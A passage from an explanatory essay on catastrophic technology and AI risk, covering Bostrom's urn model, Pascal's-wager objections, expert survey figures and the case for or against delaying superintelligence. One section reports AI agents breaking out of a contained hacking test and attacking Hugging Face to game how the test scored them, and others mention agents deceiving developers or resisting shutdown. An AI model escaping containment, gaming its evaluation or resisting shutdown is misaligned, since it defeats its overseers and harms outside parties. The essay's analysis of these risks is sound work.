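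The trade-off depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose there is a 5% chance that this century brings an invention that only mass surveillance could contain, and that surveillance would succeed 80% of the time. Surveillance would then lower the chance of devastation by 4 percentage points. The world would be worse off if surveillance also had a 5% chance of producing an equally harmful tyranny, but better off if that chance were 2%. Bostrom suggests that safeguards could reduce the danger of tyranny, such as requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. Both are possible, but tyranny has historical precedents, while the invention that surveillance is supposed to stop is hypothetical.

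### Inventions that might rescue us

The urn may also contain antidotes. Vaccines or better protective equipment could make an engineered disease harmless, and a society that stops inventing gives up its chance of finding them. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that every black ball probably has at least one antidote, because white balls far outnumber black ones. It concludes that faster and broader progress can reduce the danger.

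An antidote helps only if it arrives in time. If a black ball and its single antidote come out in random order, the antidote comes first half the time. With ten such pairs, the chance that all ten antidotes come first is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If each of the ten black balls instead has nine antidotes, any one of which is enough, the chance of being safe is 90% for each black ball and about 35% for all ten.

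The essay also argues that drawing many balls at once is safer, because a black ball and its antidote may then come out together. This helps only if each handful is a large share of the urn. If there are 100 balls and people draw ten at a time, the chance that the black ball and its antidote come out together is 9/99, or about 9%. That raises the chance of being safe from 50% to about 55%. With a million balls and handfuls of ten, the improvement almost disappears.

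An antidote also has to be deployed after it is discovered. A terrorist may need to release a disease only once, whereas a vaccine has to reach billions of people. But many more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one. And if a dangerous invention comes before its antidote, faster progress leaves less time for someone to use it before the antidote arrives. So antidotes weaken the case for slowing all invention, but they don't show that people should speed all of it up.

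Bostrom's alternative is differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This requires telling the two apart, which regulators can get wrong. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* gives the example of laser enrichment of uranium, which could serve both power stations and weapons. A ban might stop companies that want cheap fuel but do little to stop governments that want bombs.

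Narrower measures are available when people can already see a specific danger. Bostrom suggests background checks in some laboratories, better monitoring of disease outbreaks, and having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order so that fewer people need their own machines. These measures would be worthwhile against known biological threats even if the urn contained no black ball, but they would not protect against a black ball from another field.

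## Advanced AI and the charge of Pascal's wager

Some of the scientists who build artificial intelligence (AI) think it could kill everyone. They mainly fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. Nobody has built superintelligence, but people can already study its forerunners, which they can't do for the unknown inventions in Bostrom's urn. Critics say the case for guarding against superintelligence repeats Pascal's wager.

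### Doctorow against Bengio

The writer Cory Doctorow made this charge in April 2026 in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, a post on his website Pluralistic. A week earlier he had debated Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for research that led to today's AI. Bengio founded LawZero, which aims to develop safe and open AI as a public good. According to Doctorow, Bengio insisted that doing nothing was irresponsible because superhuman AI might do terrible harm.

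Doctorow doubts that current methods will ever produce intelligence. He also objects that nobody could tell when they had lost the wager, because believers could always say that the next trillion dollars would produce a superhuman machine. By his count, people had already spent more than $1.4 trillion on AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asking for another $2 trillion to $3 trillion.

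This is a fair complaint about any prediction without a deadline. But most of those trillions went toward making AI more powerful, while Bengio was arguing for precautions. Precautions can cost far less, and people can drop them if AI stops improving.

Doctorow ended by offering Bengio what he called a side-bet. They would first build open public technology to curb large corporations, which he considers the real artificial life forms beyond human control. If a hostile AI were still a threat afterwards, he would help fight it. Doctorow thinks the first step is worth taking even if superintelligence never arrives, so he doesn't need to estimate its probability. But the plan addresses Bengio's concern only if there is enough time left for the second step.

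The usual reply to the charge is that the probabilities are not tiny. Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20% in 2023, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, the blogger at Thing of Things describes asking people who work on AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. Answers included 10%, 20%, 50% and occasionally 99%, but nobody said one in a sextillion. The blogger's own guess was about 1%, which is still a chance people know how to plan for. The post also acknowledges that this sample is biased, because people who study the evidence and expect no catastrophe usually find other work.

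This reply addresses the first of the four questions from the section on Pascal's wager, whether the conclusion would hold however low the probability was, but not the second, whether evidence supports the probability estimate.

### Surveys of experts

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). In one question, they asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. The median answer among the 1,321 people who responded was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

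AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. The median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18%, according to SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. This question received 1,489 answers, and only about a tenth of the people invited took part in the survey. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. They answered before the AI incidents of 2026.

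More recent answers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answered questions between 19 May and 10 June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). One question concerned an AI catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The experts answered separately for a world where AI remains a capable assistant and one where, by 2030, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The 277 experts in an earlier round, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), included 63 computer scientists, 60 economists, 57 people from industry and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

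For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants can revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. The summary *Prioritizing risks from AI* reports that the experts put the chance of catastrophe at more than 10% if developers carry on as they are. But a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe.

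| Survey | Date of answers | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | The same | Median 10% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Published June 2026 | More than a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses | More than 10% |
| LEAP, slow progress | May–June 2026 | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | Median 2% |
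| LEAP, rapid progress | May–June 2026 | The same | Median 10% |

10% appears three times in the table, each time with a different meaning. Disempowerment could leave everyone alive, and the death of a tenth of humanity would leave billions of survivors. LEAP's figures also depend on how fast AI advances. Someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance and treats every other case as slow would put the risk by 2100 at about 4% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%).

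The experts disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in its forecasts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

Estimates from AI systems agree much more closely, but their agreement is weak evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the estimates were between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models are trained on much of the same text, including reports of these surveys, so they may be repeating the published figures.

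Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer and Nobel laureate, called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that people inside an AI company can use 10% to mean that they are extremely uncertain.

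### Three different probabilities

Even a high probability of catastrophe doesn't settle whether a precaution is worthwhile. Three separate probabilities matter: that the catastrophe happens, that people acting together prevent it, and that one person's effort prevents it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that regulation and safety research could together reduce it to 8%. Collective action then has a 2% chance of preventing the catastrophe. If 10,000 people do the work and contribute equally, each has a 2 in a million chance of preventing it (0.02 ÷ 10,000). With 8 billion lives at stake, the whole effort saves 160 million lives in expectation, and each person saves 16,000.

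The table compares this example with two others.

| Case | Catastrophe happens | Collective action prevents it | One of 10,000 people prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10% | 2% | 2 in a million |
| A smaller danger that is easy to reduce | 1% | 0.5% | 1 in 2 million |
| A larger danger that is very hard to reduce | 50% | 0.001% | 1 in a billion |

The catastrophe is 50 times as likely in the last row as in the second, but each person's effort is 500 times less likely to prevent it.

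The philosopher Elliott Thornley used this distinction in April 2026 to argue that work on AI safety could be a Pascal's mugging even if catastrophe is likely. He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads, or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. When you object that this sounds like a mugging, the stranger replies that the chance of hell is 50%. You should still refuse, because your decision should depend on the chance that paying makes a difference, and the stranger is almost certainly lying.

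Thornley does not think AI safety work is a Pascal's mugging, because he believes one person's chance of making a difference is high enough. The outcome is still undecided, and he estimates that his readers are at most about four steps from presidents and the heads of AI companies, whom they can influence through the people in between.

This is less reassuring the more influence is lost at each step. If each of four people has a 10% chance of persuading the next, the message has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through. If each has a 1% chance, that falls to 1 in 100 million. The message must then change a decision that matters, so a long chain of influence can bring the overall chance close to the 1 in 10 billion that Lewis thought could count as Pascalian.

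Trying to prevent a catastrophe might also make one more likely. One reply to Thornley was that many people in AI safety think some of their colleagues' respected projects increase the danger, though they disagree about which ones. Suppose a person's work has a 5-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 3-in-a-million chance of causing one that would not otherwise have happened. The work then reduces the overall risk by 2 in a million. If the chance of causing a catastrophe were 6 in a million instead, the work would increase the overall risk by 1 in a million.

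A government deciding whether to regulate AI needs the collective probability, as does anyone testing Doctorow's charge against public precautions. The surveys don't measure it. LEAP's comparison of slow and rapid progress comes closest, with a difference of 8 percentage points in the risk by 2100. But progress might be slow because AI is hard to improve, so we can't infer from this difference how much a law that slowed progress would reduce the risk.

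A commenter on Hanania's article suggested that some forecasters may be optimistic because they expect governments to restrict AI. If so, their low estimates of the risk are not an argument against restrictions.

### Can anyone know the probability?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways to support such an estimate and thought none worked.

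One way to estimate a probability is to find a reference class, a set of similar past events. Insurers can predict car accidents because there have been millions of them, but AI has never driven a species extinct. Another way is to calculate the probability from a well-tested theory, as astronomers did for the asteroid 2024 YR4. Nobody has such a theory for how an AI more capable than humans would behave. The last way is to trust people who have forecast well before. Elections and wars happen often enough to test forecasters' skill, but that skill may not carry over to an event that has never occurred.

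Testing even a 1% forecast would take many events. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated disasters a 1% chance. If the forecasts are right, there is only about a 5% chance that none of the disasters happens, so if none did, that would be evidence against the forecasts. Forecasts of extinction by AI can't be tested this way, because there aren't hundreds of separate cases to observe and no one would survive an extinction to check the forecast.

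Answers can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since set out their own view of AI without attaching probabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in 2025 in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world slowly and remained under human control. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient, and they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

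They present this as the median outcome, and they could be right about the median even if the worst outcomes are not improbable. Someone who thinks AI has a 90% chance of being a normal technology and a 10% chance of killing everyone can agree with their forecast and still want strong precautions.

In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that existential threats were among the "valid things to worry about" and that he was glad people were studying them. His main reason for doubt is that so many bottlenecks separate a more capable AI from its effects on the world that he expects those effects to take decades.

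*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and others, 2025) lists near-term expectations that Kapoor's side shares with forecasters who fear superintelligence much sooner. Both sides expect AI to keep failing at some routine tasks and to remain unsuitable for work that demands very high reliability until at least the end of 2029. People can check these predictions within a few years, so they partly answer Doctorow's question about how anyone would know they had lost.

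The objection that the numbers are unreliable doesn't show that the danger is small, because it applies to an estimate of one in a million as much as to an estimate of 10%.

### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price concludes that people who want to dismiss the danger of advanced AI carry the burden of proof. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he defends the rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He wrote the paper in response to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and deal with the harm AI does today.

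His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed its booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, had warned his managers of such a disaster six months earlier. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, but NASA officials objected, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers.

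NASA's management aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 for space shuttle flights. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, found that the agency's engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. By the time the shuttles retired, NASA had lost two in 135 flights, so the engineers were about right.

Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough guide to how much risk is acceptable. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk from a technology that could kill everyone. At that limit, the expected loss is still 800 lives (8 billion ÷ 10 million). A 10% chance of catastrophe would be a million times the limit.

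Price considers the objection that Boisjoly had objective evidence and AI researchers do not, and answers that this is a difference of degree. NASA had no large trials to rely on either, and risk managers often have to work with experts' rough judgements. But the difference in degree is large, because Boisjoly's team had helped design the part that failed and the shuttle had already flown 24 times. Price also admits that his rule could forbid everything if someone claims a large enough disaster, and he relies on expert judgement to prevent this. He thinks the problem doesn't arise for AI, because experts claim probabilities that are far from tiny.

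The *Challenger* case supports investigating a warning and delaying a launch when the delay would do little harm. NASA could have waited for a warmer day. People can use the rule to decide when to take a danger seriously, but they still need to estimate what a precaution would achieve before deciding how much to give up for it. The post *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* applies similar reasoning to AI. It argues that if there is even a 1% chance that people will develop, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive, they should urgently investigate and invest in precautions.

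### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke out of an isolated test of their hacking skills at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. SMARTmania reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to trick it.

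The attack shows that AI agents can leave an environment meant to contain them, coordinate in large numbers and break into a real company in pursuit of a goal that nobody intended. Until recently this was speculation. These are early steps in many accounts of how people could lose control of AI.

Nobody has observed the later steps. Broad and Metz point out in *AI could possibly end humanity* that companies can still switch off agents that misbehave, though some experts worry that future systems will resist. Nobody has seen an AI system that could survive without people to run its power stations and data centres, or one that killed people on a large scale to achieve its own goal.

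Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* asks how a program could get from hacking computers to killing 8 billion people. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that it could trick someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, replies that a design alone is not enough, because the process fails unless the temperature and the order of the steps are right. Xing's point makes this route less likely, but it doesn't rule out others, such as an attack on infrastructure.

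Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects more generally that people need to be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. The early steps now meet that standard because developers can test whether agents break out or deceive them, but the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone does not, since the only direct test would be to build one.

How much the attack should change someone's mind depends on how unlikely such an attack would be if AI were safe. Suppose it is twice as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that is not. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% should raise it to about 18%, and someone who put it at 0.1% should raise it to about 0.2%. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of about 90.

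Later incidents may give a clearer warning. LEAP's median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Some panel members expect such events to make governments act before anything much worse happens. Government action would help if dangerous systems fail visibly on a small scale first, but a system that hid its intentions until it was powerful might give no warning.

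### The cost of delay

Some people wager in the opposite direction. They argue that slowing down advanced AI would deprive people of the enormous benefits it could bring. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

Bostrom's comparison with dangerous surgery, described in the section on extinction, sets the highest acceptable risk at 1 − 40/*Y*, where *Y* is the number of years that people alive today can expect to live if superintelligence goes well, and 40 is the number without it. He uses 1,400 years for *Y*, the average time people would live if everyone kept the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old.

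| Expected years of life if superintelligence goes well | Highest acceptable risk that it kills everyone |
|---|---|
| 60 | 33% |
| 400 | 90% |
| 1,400 | 97% |
| 1.4 million | 99.997% |

The last row, which is not Bostrom's, shows that someone who promises a long enough life can use the formula to justify almost any risk, just as the mugger can by promising more happy days. The benefits are also as unprecedented as the catastrophe, since nobody has lived to 1,400. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about missing reference classes and theories therefore applies to them too.

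Most people also don't value every year of life equally. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or kills them at once. When he gives each extra year less value than the one before, the optimal wait in his model is longer.

Developers can also delay superintelligence without giving it up. On Bostrom's assumptions, people have about a 2.5% chance of dying in any year before it arrives. A one-year delay therefore raises life expectancy only if:

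0.975 × (1 − later risk) × 1,400 + 1 > (1 − present risk) × 1,400

The added 1 is the year that people live through while they wait.

| Present risk that superintelligence kills everyone | What the risk must fall below within a year |
|---|---|
| 50% | 48.8% |
| 20% | 18.0% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 1% | No reduction is enough |

If the risk is 20%, safety research has to remove about a tenth of it in a year to justify the delay. If the risk is 1%, people alive today would lose more from the delay than they could gain. These figures leave out future generations. Bostrom had planned a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk but set it aside.

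Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months after the system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. The best pause typically lasts from a few months to a few years. It could be much longer if medicine found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence, since fewer people would die during the wait. Bostrom does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

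The plan also assumes that a developer can reach this capability without losing control, and can then stop. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory already in some danger from its existing systems. Pausing for another month of research makes later development safer but prolongs that danger, so it is worthwhile only if the gain in safety is larger than the added risk. The laboratory may also have more computing power when it resumes, which could make later progress faster and harder to control.

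People disagree about delaying advanced AI partly because they compare delay with different alternatives. Axios notes that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk of death from a plane or a drug. A passenger can wait for a safer plane, but a patient with a fatal illness might accept a 10% risk from an operation. Bostrom adds that old or ill people have more reason to want superintelligence soon than young, healthy people, though all would face the same risk of extinction.

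In a survey reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. In one version of his model, developers test the system repeatedly, release it early if it keeps passing and hold it back if it fails. This works better than fixing a release date in advance, but only if the people in charge are willing to wait when the tests go badly.
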